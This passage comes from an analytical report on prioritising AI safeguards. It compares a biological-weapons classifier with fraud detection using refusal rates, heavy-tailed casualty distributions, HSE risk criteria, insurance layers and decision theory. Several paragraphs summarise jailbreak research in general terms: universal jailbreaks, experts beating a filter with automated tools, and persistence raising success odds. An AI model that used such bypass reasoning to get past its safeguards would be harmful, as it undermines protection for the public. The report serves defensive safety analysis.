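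Refusals also have a downside, even at a rate of 0.05%. A service that handles 100 million requests a day would turn away 50,000, nearly all of them harmless because real attackers are rare. Sharma and colleagues found that their filter's wrongful refusals rose more for questions about chemistry, so students and scientists would be wrongly refused more often than other users.

All these tests measure whether attackers can get forbidden information, not whether an attack succeeds. Sharma and colleagues connect the two with a simple model in which an attacker has to complete many steps and has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each. If partial answers were useless and the steps independent, the attacker would have a 0.6% chance of getting all the answers for a ten-step process. But a method that defeats the filter at one step will often defeat it at the next, so the researchers worry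 most about universal jailbreaks.

### The missing figures for fraud and other frequent harms

No published test seems to give the same three figures (attempts blocked, harmless requests refused and computing power used) for a safeguard against fraud, phishing or abusive imagery. The example assumes, without test data, that the developer's detection system stops a tenth of AI-related fraud. Researchers know more about losses from fraud than about deaths from biological attacks, but they have tested the weapons filters far more than the fraud safeguards.

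This may be partly because such requests are harder to recognise. A question about making a nerve agent is suspicious in itself, but a request for a polite letter about an overdue invoice could come from a criminal or an accountant, and a filter strict enough to stop the criminal would also refuse many accountants. A test that submits one forbidden question at a time also can't evaluate safeguards that look for patterns across accounts. Testing safeguards against abusive imagery is legally difficult too, since in many countries a tester who generated sexual images of children could be committing a crime.

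Fraud happens often, which is a large advantage for an experimenter. A developer could turn on its detection system for a random half of its accounts and ask banks or the police to trace frauds back to the accounts behind them. With about 1,500 traced frauds in the unprotected half, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% reduction in fraud. The FBI received more than 22,000 AI-related complaints in 2025, so 1,500 is conceivable, although tracing that many would be hard. Criminals might also move from the protected accounts to the unprotected ones, which would make the system look more effective than it is. The same test of a biological filter would require about 1,500 biological attacks.

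Most losses from routine fraud are of similar size, so the share of attempts stopped is a fair estimate of the share of harm prevented, though a few very large thefts could distort the amount of money saved.

### Average and tail effectiveness

For mass-casualty attacks, the share of attempts a safeguard stops can be a badly misleading measure of the harm it prevents. Suppose 900 novices and 100 capable attackers ask a model for help with an attack each year. Each novice who gets help causes 1 death on average, and each capable attacker who gets help causes 100. A filter that stops 880 of the novices and 20 of the capable attackers stops 90% of attempts, but it reduces expected deaths from assisted attacks by only about 26%, from 10,900 to 8,020.

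Deaths without the filter: 900 × 1 + 100 × 100 = 10,900

Deaths with the filter: 20 × 1 + 80 × 100 = 8,020

The filter stops 90% of the attackers but leaves 74% of the expected deaths. If capable attackers were no more deadly than novices, it would leave 10%. It would leave half if capable attackers were about 14 times as deadly, which is not a large difference in a heavy-tailed distribution.

A developer who took the 90% at face value would also get the break-even tail index wrong. Suppose the competing detection system prevents 90% of the harm from attacks that kill fewer than 1,000 people, and capable attackers are behind all the attacks above that level. If the developer also enters 90% for the filter's effectiveness, the two safeguards break even at an index of 1.06, compared with about 0.9 for the correct figure of 20%. Correcting the figure would still leave the filter first at the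 index for epidemics, about 0.7, but would put the detection system first at an index of 1.

Testing has already shown a gap of this kind. Participants in Anthropic's paid programme found no universal jailbreak that drew fully detailed answers from an intermediate version of the new filter. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that expert testers outside the programme did find some, though they needed considerable effort and automated tools. In Zhang's study of novices, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive biological information despite the models' safeguards. Developers may have chosen to allow many of those questions, so this doesn't show that a dedicated weapons filter would fail as often.

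Persistence alone can produce a gap in success rates. If 4.4% of jailbreaks succeed, as in the automated test of 2025, a person who tries once will almost always fail. If each attempt's chance is independent, a person who tries 50 different jailbreaks would get through about 90% of the time, but one who tries ten would get through only 36% of the time. A developer can therefore reduce the risk from persistent users by suspending accounts that keep setting off the filter.

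The gap may also be smaller than in the example. Defeating filters takes different skills from biology, and a dangerous biologist may be no better at it than anyone else. Getting past the filter can also make the model's answers worse. When Cunningham and colleagues tried two evasion methods on a set of graduate-level science questions, the model's score fell from 74% to 49% with one and 32% with the other. However, a novice can copy a method that an expert has published, at least until the developer blocks it.

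AI may also help experts in ways that a trial of novices can't detect. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that AI agents can "raise the ceiling", because an expert can use them to test and improve far more designs than before. That would make the worst attacks worse as well as more likely. A laboratory trial in which experienced biologists do harmless tasks could measure part of this effect, but nobody appears to have published one.

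Tests of filters could report results separately for testers of different skill with little extra effort, but few experts are available to recruit. If 30 independent expert teams attacked a filter and all of them failed, the true success rate for such teams could still be nearly 10%. Even that much assurance would be valuable, because in the example above, a filter that stopped 90% of the capable attackers, and as many novices as before, would leave 9% of the expected deaths instead of 74%.

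## Ways to choose when the tail cannot be estimated

The developer has to spend the money before anyone knows the tail index. The evidence on mass-casualty attacks is consistent with a value from about 0.5 to 1.4, and either safeguard could rank first within that range. Finance, industrial safety, insurance and philosophy all have rules for such choices. Most of these rules replace the tail index with another number, which often determines the ranking.

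### Publishing the break-even point

The most modest proposal is to publish the break-even tail index instead of a ranking. In the earlier dollar comparison, the developer would report that the biological filter ranks first if the tail index is below 1.07 or 0.87, depending on the estimate of AI-related fraud. People who expect AI-enabled attacks to resemble natural epidemics would still disagree about the ranking with people who expect them to resemble past terrorism, but both groups would know that they disagree about the tail index.

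A developer who finds both views plausible can report a break-even credence as well. The filter was worth about $260 million a year at an index of 1.4 and $21 billion at 0.5. If p is the credence in 0.5 and detection is worth $630 million, the two safeguards tie when:

(1 − p) × $0.26 billion + p × $21 billion = $0.63 billion

This gives a p of about 1.8%. The filter's values assume that it has a hundredth of the effect of the full package of biological safeguards. That fraction was a guess, so the table also shows the result for a thousandth.

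| Filter's effect, relative to the full package | Break-even credence if detection is worth $630 million | Break-even credence if detection is worth $1.7 billion |
|---|---|---|
| One hundredth | 1.8% | 6.9% |
| One thousandth | 29% | 81% |

Few people who have seen the historical records would give 0.5 a probability below 2%, but many would give it one below 81%. The developer can't measure the tail but can partly test how well the filter works, and the table shows that such a test could settle the choice.

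One objection is that a break-even point doesn't settle the choice of safeguard, so a board that receives one may ask for more research. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, which explains how Britain's Health and Safety Executive makes decisions, calls this "paralysis by analysis", in which the need for more information becomes an excuse for putting off the decision.

### Counting only the worst cases

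Banks and insurers often judge a risk by its worst cases. Value at risk is the loss that only a chosen fraction of cases exceed, such as 1 in 1,000. Expected shortfall, also called conditional value at risk, is the average loss in the cases that exceed it. In the running example, with a tail index of 1.4 and a fraction of 1 in 1,000, the value at risk is 139 deaths per attack and the expected shortfall is about 480. These measures suit an organisation that could survive many small losses but not one huge loss.

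Ahn and Kim (2025), in *Data-Driven Sequential Sampling for Tail Risk Mitigation*, proved that the choice of measure stops mattering far enough into the tail. They considered the chance of a loss above a threshold, the expected excess over it, value at risk and expected shortfall. If one option has a strictly lighter tail than all the others, every one of these measures eventually picks it. (They use "tail index" for 1/a, so the option they pick has the smallest index in their terms and the largest a.)

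The option with the lighter tail may give the lower chance of catastrophe only at very high death tolls. Suppose one option leaves 100 times as many attacks as another, but with a tail index of 1.4 instead of 1.2. The first option has the lighter tail, but it is less likely to lead to a catastrophe only if that means more than 10 billion deaths, which is more people than are alive.

The theorem also can't rank the filter against the detection system, because the tail index of the remaining harm is the same with either. A filter that stops half of the attacks above 1,000 deaths halves the chance of every larger toll, but it doesn't change how quickly that chance falls as the toll rises. The detection system has no effect on those attacks.

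A tail measure can still rank the safeguards, but the ranking depends on how many attacks count as the worst. The next table keeps the index at 1.4 and shows how many of the deaths in the worst attacks come from attacks that kill more than 1,000 people, the only ones the filter can stop.

| Attacks counted | Deaths in the mildest of them | Share of deaths from attacks above 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1 | 6% |
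| Worst 1 in 100 | 27 | 23% |
| Worst 1 in 1,000 | 139 | 45% |
| Worst 1 in 10,000 | 720 | 88% |

If the developer looks at the worst 1 in 1,000, an equally effective detection system still prevents slightly more of the deaths than the filter. At 1 in 10,000, the filter prevents seven times as many as the detection system. If the developer counts only attacks that kill more than 1,000 people, any filter ranks first, however weak.

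Ahn and Kim suggest a more sensible use, applying their method only to options whose expected loss is already acceptable. The developer would first discard any safeguard that does too little good on average, then use the tail to choose among the rest.

The tail is also hard to estimate, because a record of 1,000 attacks has a 90% chance of containing none as bad as the worst 1 in 10,000. Ahn and Kim instead estimate the tail index from simulated losses, for example from tests of self-driving software, but nobody can simulate epidemics that realistically. Expected shortfall is infinite when the index is 1 or below and losses have no cap. Chen and Wang cite published index estimates of 0.6 to 0.7 for cyber losses, so this could apply to them as well as to epidemics. When an infinite mean is possible, Chen and Wang advise using statistics based on the ranking of losses. One of these, value at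 risk, stays finite, but it doesn't measure how bad the losses beyond it are.

### Limits on the frequency of large accidents

Safety engineers plot the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people against N, and call the result an F-N curve. A regulator can draw a limit line on the same chart and reject any site whose curve rises above it. For one point on such a line, HSE proposes that an accident that kills 50 or more people should be intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The figure comes from a study of the industrial installations on Canvey Island in the Thames. Ministers judged the risk from those installations just tolerable after improvements. HSE says the criterion applies directly only to major industrial installations.

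HSE's since-withdrawn guidance for inspectors of major chemical sites, *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, extends this point to a line with a slope of −1. An accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times rarer, so the limit is 1 in 100,000 a year for 1,000 deaths and 1 in 10 million a year for 100,000 deaths. The Dutch rule for industrial sites has a steeper slope of −2, which requires such an accident to be 100 times rarer. A line that steep through HSE's point would allow an accident with 1,000 deaths only once in 2 million years. According to TÜV Rheinland's *Societal risk criteria*, a steep line favours designs that can't cause very large accidents, but regulators' limits vary widely.

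A regulator who picks the slope of the line is deciding which tails are too heavy, because the slope has the same meaning as a tail index. If a hazard's index is lower than the line's steepness, its curve will cross the line, provided the hazard can kill enough people. Suppose an attack that kills at least one person happens once a century. With an index of 1.4, its curve stays within HSE's line at every severity but crosses the steeper line at about 680 deaths. With an index of 0.5, it exceeds HSE's line for every toll above one death.

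A developer can apply a limit without knowing the average death toll or putting a price on a life. Even with the full package of safeguards, the biosecurity experts' forecast of a 0.4% annual chance of an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths is 40,000 times HSE's limit. That limit is for one site rather than the whole world, but even 10,000 sites at the limit would add up to only 0.1% a year. The biological filter therefore ranks first, and further biological safeguards also rank ahead of other safeguards until the risk is far lower. Fraud does not appear on the chart because it rarely kills anyone.

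The same threat looks much less serious under HSE's limits for individuals. HSE regards an annual risk of death of 1 in a million as broadly acceptable, and 1 in 10,000 as the highest that anyone should impose on the public. The 58,000 expected deaths a year derived earlier from Righetti's model come to an annual risk of about 1 in 140,000 for each person alive. HSE would call that tolerable if it were kept as low as reasonably practicable.

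Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, object that limit lines are inconsistent and can lead to unreasonable conclusions. One reason is that a site can fail because of a single point on its curve. If a site's only possible accident would kill exactly 50 people and happens once in 4,000 years, the site breaks HSE's limit, though its expected deaths are only 0.0125 a year. A second site that stays just under the line for every death toll up to 10,000 passes, though its expected deaths are about 0.1 a year, eight times as many. Evans and Verlander would instead minimise expected disutility, the average harm from accidents, but that average depends on the tail, which the developer cannot estimate.

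### Paying more than a safeguard is worth

British safety law offers a softer way to favour preventing disasters. A company must adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. HSE calls the ratio of cost to benefit the proportion factor. The acceptable factor starts at 1 and rises to a suggested maximum of 10 as the risk approaches the intolerable level, though HSE says it is unclear how it should rise in between. HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports* adds that the judgment of gross disproportion should reflect the possibility of "large numbers of people being killed in one go".

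A factor in this range could reverse the developer's ranking. At an index of 1.4, the filter is worth $260 million a year. It would match detection if multiplied by 2.4 when detection is worth $630 million, or by 6.5 when detection is worth $1.7 billion.

The developer could also let the weight of each death grow smoothly with the severity of the attack. Suppose the weight doubles with each tenfold increase in the number killed, so that a death in an attack that kills 1,000 people counts eight times as much as a single killing. Weighting harm by severity to the power k has the same effect on the tail share as lowering the tail index by k, and doubling at each tenfold step makes k about 0.3. The break-even index in the running example therefore rises from 1.06 to 1.36. If the weight tripled at each step, the break-even index would be 1.54, and the filter would come first even with a tail like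 terrorism's.

The best argument for giving disasters extra weight is that they cause harm that a count of deaths leaves out, such as the collapse of hospitals or public order. But a developer who picks the filter for this reason at an index of 1.4 gives up $630 million of benefit for $260 million, so the uncounted harm the filter prevents should be worth at least the $370 million difference. Estimating that harm and adding it to the benefit would be clearer. HSE seems to have had similar doubts. It notes in its guidance that researchers had questioned explicit extra weight for large accidents, and it tells inspectors to rely on expected deaths.

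### Separate budgets and minimum protections

A developer can also avoid the comparison by setting separate budgets for catastrophic and ordinary harms. The best reason to do so is diminishing returns, which let the developer do well without knowing which index is right. Suppose half the money buys 80% of either safeguard's effect. At an index of 1.4, splitting the budget equally prevents $710 million of harm a year, compared with $630 million from spending everything on detection. At 0.5, the split prevents $17 billion, compared with $21 billion from spending everything on the filter.

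If half the money buys half the effect, an equal split is an expensive hedge. At 0.5, it loses about $10 billion a year compared with buying only the filter. At 1.4, buying only the filter would lose just $370 million compared with buying only detection. Someone also has to choose the shares, and a fixed share can stay in place after the reasons for it are gone. Some cyber safeguards prevent both kinds of loss, so they don't fit neatly into either budget.

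A minimum level of protection against each harm is easier to justify than a fixed share of the budget. HSE expects companies to control every significant hazard at least as well as established good practice requires, regardless of the estimated risk. It weighs the costs and benefits of doing more only after that standard is met. Under the same rule, the developer would set up a basic biological filter and basic fraud detection before ranking any safeguards. The biological filter would be cheap, since the newest filters add only about 1% to computing costs.

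It is hard to say what counts as basic. HSE acknowledges that a new hazard may have no established good practice, and that a rule based on the best available technology can ignore costs. Its example is a rule that requires a furniture factory to be as clean as a medicine factory.

### Why large catastrophes can't be ranked one at a time

All these rules compare safeguards by the harm each would prevent on its own. Martin and Pindyck (2015) show in *Averting Catastrophes* that this fails when the safeguards cost a large part of a society's income. Even if each one is worth more than it costs, buying them all can be a mistake.

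In Martin and Pindyck's simplest example, two catastrophes will certainly happen at a future date unless society prevents them. Each would halve consumption. Preventing one costs 35% of consumption, both today and at the future date. They use the same kind of utility function as Weitzman, with η at 2, so welfare is minus the sum of 1/consumption at the two dates. Today's consumption is 1 before any payment.

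| Catastrophes prevented | Consumption today | Consumption later | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5 |
| One | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Both | 0.4225 | 0.4225 | −4.73 |

Society would pay up to 40% of its consumption to prevent either catastrophe alone. Preventing each one costs 35%, so each passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. But the best choice is to prevent only one, because paying for the first leaves society poorer and makes any further loss of consumption matter more. Society would then give up only 33% of what remains to prevent the second, which is less than the 35% it would cost.

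Starting with the most valuable safeguard doesn't solve the problem. In another of their examples, preventing the first of three catastrophes is worth half of consumption and costs a third, while preventing either of the other two is worth three-eighths and costs a fifth. If society can prevent only one, it should prevent the first, but if it can prevent any number, it should prevent only the other two. It can likewise be better to prevent many small catastrophes than one large one. If society faced a long list of independent catastrophes, and preventing each was worth 2% of consumption and cost 1.5%, it should prevent only about 17 of them.

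These results matter more to governments than to the developer. Even at $21 billion a year, the filter is worth only about 0.02% of a world economy of more than $100 trillion, so buying it raises the benefit required of the next safeguard by about the same percentage. Martin and Pindyck agree that the ordinary rule works for a few projects that are small relative to the economy. It also works for large ones if utility is the logarithm of consumption. But a government considering expensive programmes against pandemics, cyberattacks and climate change would have to compare whole combinations of them, not just estimate each threat by itself.

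### How insurers deal with the tail

Insurers often refuse to cover a tail they can't price. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* describes how they have begun to do this with AI. The Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, filed wording that has let them exclude generative AI from general liability policies since January 2026. Several large insurers have filed their own exclusions, and state regulators have approved more than 80% of these forms. A few specialists sell explicit AI cover with limits up to $50 million. The report also recommends that ordinary policies exclude losses from a failure at the company that supplies the underlying model, because one such failure could hit thousands of customers at once.

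Excluding a risk protects the insurer but leaves the harm with someone else. The report cites the attacks of 11 September 2001 as a warning. They cost an estimated $150 billion in today's money, of which loss of life and property made up only $56 billion. Insurers then withdrew terrorism cover, which grounded airlines and halted construction projects whose loans required insurance.

The report proposes insuring catastrophic AI losses in layers, as the United States does for nuclear accidents. Private insurers pay roughly the first $500 million of a nuclear accident, the industry collectively pays about the next $13 billion, and the government deals with the rest. The industry layer for AI could be a mutual, an insurer owned jointly by the frontier developers. The better argument for a mutual is that its members would have a reason to inspect one another and pay for shared safety research,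 as nuclear operators do. Risk pooling is a weaker argument because, when losses are this heavy-tailed, it can make a large loss more likely for each member, as explained earlier.

Catastrophe bonds are another source of money. Their buyers lose their investment if a specified disaster happens, so the price would also reflect investors' estimate of the tail risk. But investors know much less about frontier models than developers do, and such bonds supply only about 0.5% of cyber cover.

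The layers skew the developer's incentives. At $8.75 million per death, an epidemic that kills 100,000 people does $875 billion of harm, and the two private layers would cover about 1.5% of it. An insurer that covers fraud can offer a discount for good fraud detection, but has no reason to reward a biological filter if it excludes epidemics. A developer who followed insurance prices would therefore buy fraud detection before a biological filter, whatever the tail index. The state could correct this by requiring security measures in return for its guarantee. A guarantee without such conditions can make the problem worse, and the report cites evidence that the American backstop for terrorism insurance encouraged carelessness.

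### Whether tiny probabilities of vast harm should decide

Some philosophers think the largest stakes should decide the ranking even when their probability is minute. *Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney, 2019) discusses an argument by Nick Bostrom, who estimated that future civilisation might support 10^52 human lives. Even with only a 1% chance that this estimate is right, he argued, reducing the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would be worth far more than a billion lives. On this view, if the biological filter reduces the risk of extinction by even that much, it ranks first, however much fraud other safeguards would prevent. HSE partly agrees, saying that society finds some risks unacceptable because their consequences are too extreme, however unlikely they are.

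Someone who always maximises expected value must give up a near-certain chance of doing great good for a tiny chance of doing vastly more, if the stakes are high enough. Critics call this fanaticism. Under this rule, anyone could claim the whole budget by making up higher stakes. One could ignore all probabilities below some cutoff, but any particular cutoff looks arbitrary.

Tarsney responds by replacing expected value with a weaker rule, stochastic dominance. One option dominates another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching each level of good, and a higher chance of reaching some level. He adds that people are very unsure how much good the world contains apart from the effects of their own choice.

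Suppose the number of lives that will go well is uncertain over a range of about a million, with every total in that range equally likely. Saving 50 lives for certain raises the chance of exceeding any given total well inside the range by 50 in a million. A 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives raises it by 100 in a million, so the gamble is better at each of those totals. But a 1-in-a-billion chance of saving lives can't raise it by more than 1 in a billion, however many lives are at stake. Tarsney proves that with enough background uncertainty of a suitable kind, an option with a higher expected value becomes better at every total. This is harder to achieve when the option's advantage depends on a tiny probability of an extreme outcome. People must therefore take reasonable gambles, like the 10% chance, but may refuse fanatical ones, like the 1-in-a-billion chance.

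The weakness of this reply is that the line moves with the background uncertainty. If the person in the example were unsure by a million billion lives instead of a million, saving 50 would raise the chance by only 1 in 20 trillion, and the 1-in-a-billion gamble could dominate. It seems odd that doubts about distant parts of the world affect what a developer ought to buy. Tarsney accepts that this seems implausible at first, but defends it.

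The developer's ordinary case for the filter doesn't depend on probabilities this small. If the filter achieves a hundredth of the package's effect, it lowers the annual chance of an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths by about 1 in 12,000. A company that refused to consider such odds would also have to ignore many ordinary industrial accidents. The charge is stronger against arguments from extinction. Under Millett and Snyder-Beattie's power-law estimate, $250 billion of health spending would lower the chance of extinction over a century by about 1 in 700,000, and most of the spending's value comes from future generations.

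The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object instead that such probabilities are too unreliable to guide policy, whatever their size. Forecasters have no set of similar past catastrophes to count and no tested theory to calculate from, so a numerical forecast is largely a guess. Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience, meaning defences that help under many possible futures. For the developer's two threats, these might include disease surveillance, screening of DNA orders and better checks at banks. Such defences also work whichever company's model an attacker uses.

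Forecasts for AI-enabled epidemics are unreliable because they would take centuries to check. But resilience also costs money, and someone has to divide that money between vaccines and bank security. Their choice implies a probability even if they never state one. On the figures above, a developer who values detection at $630 million and picks it over the filter is acting as if the chance of a tail index of 0.5 were below 1.8%.
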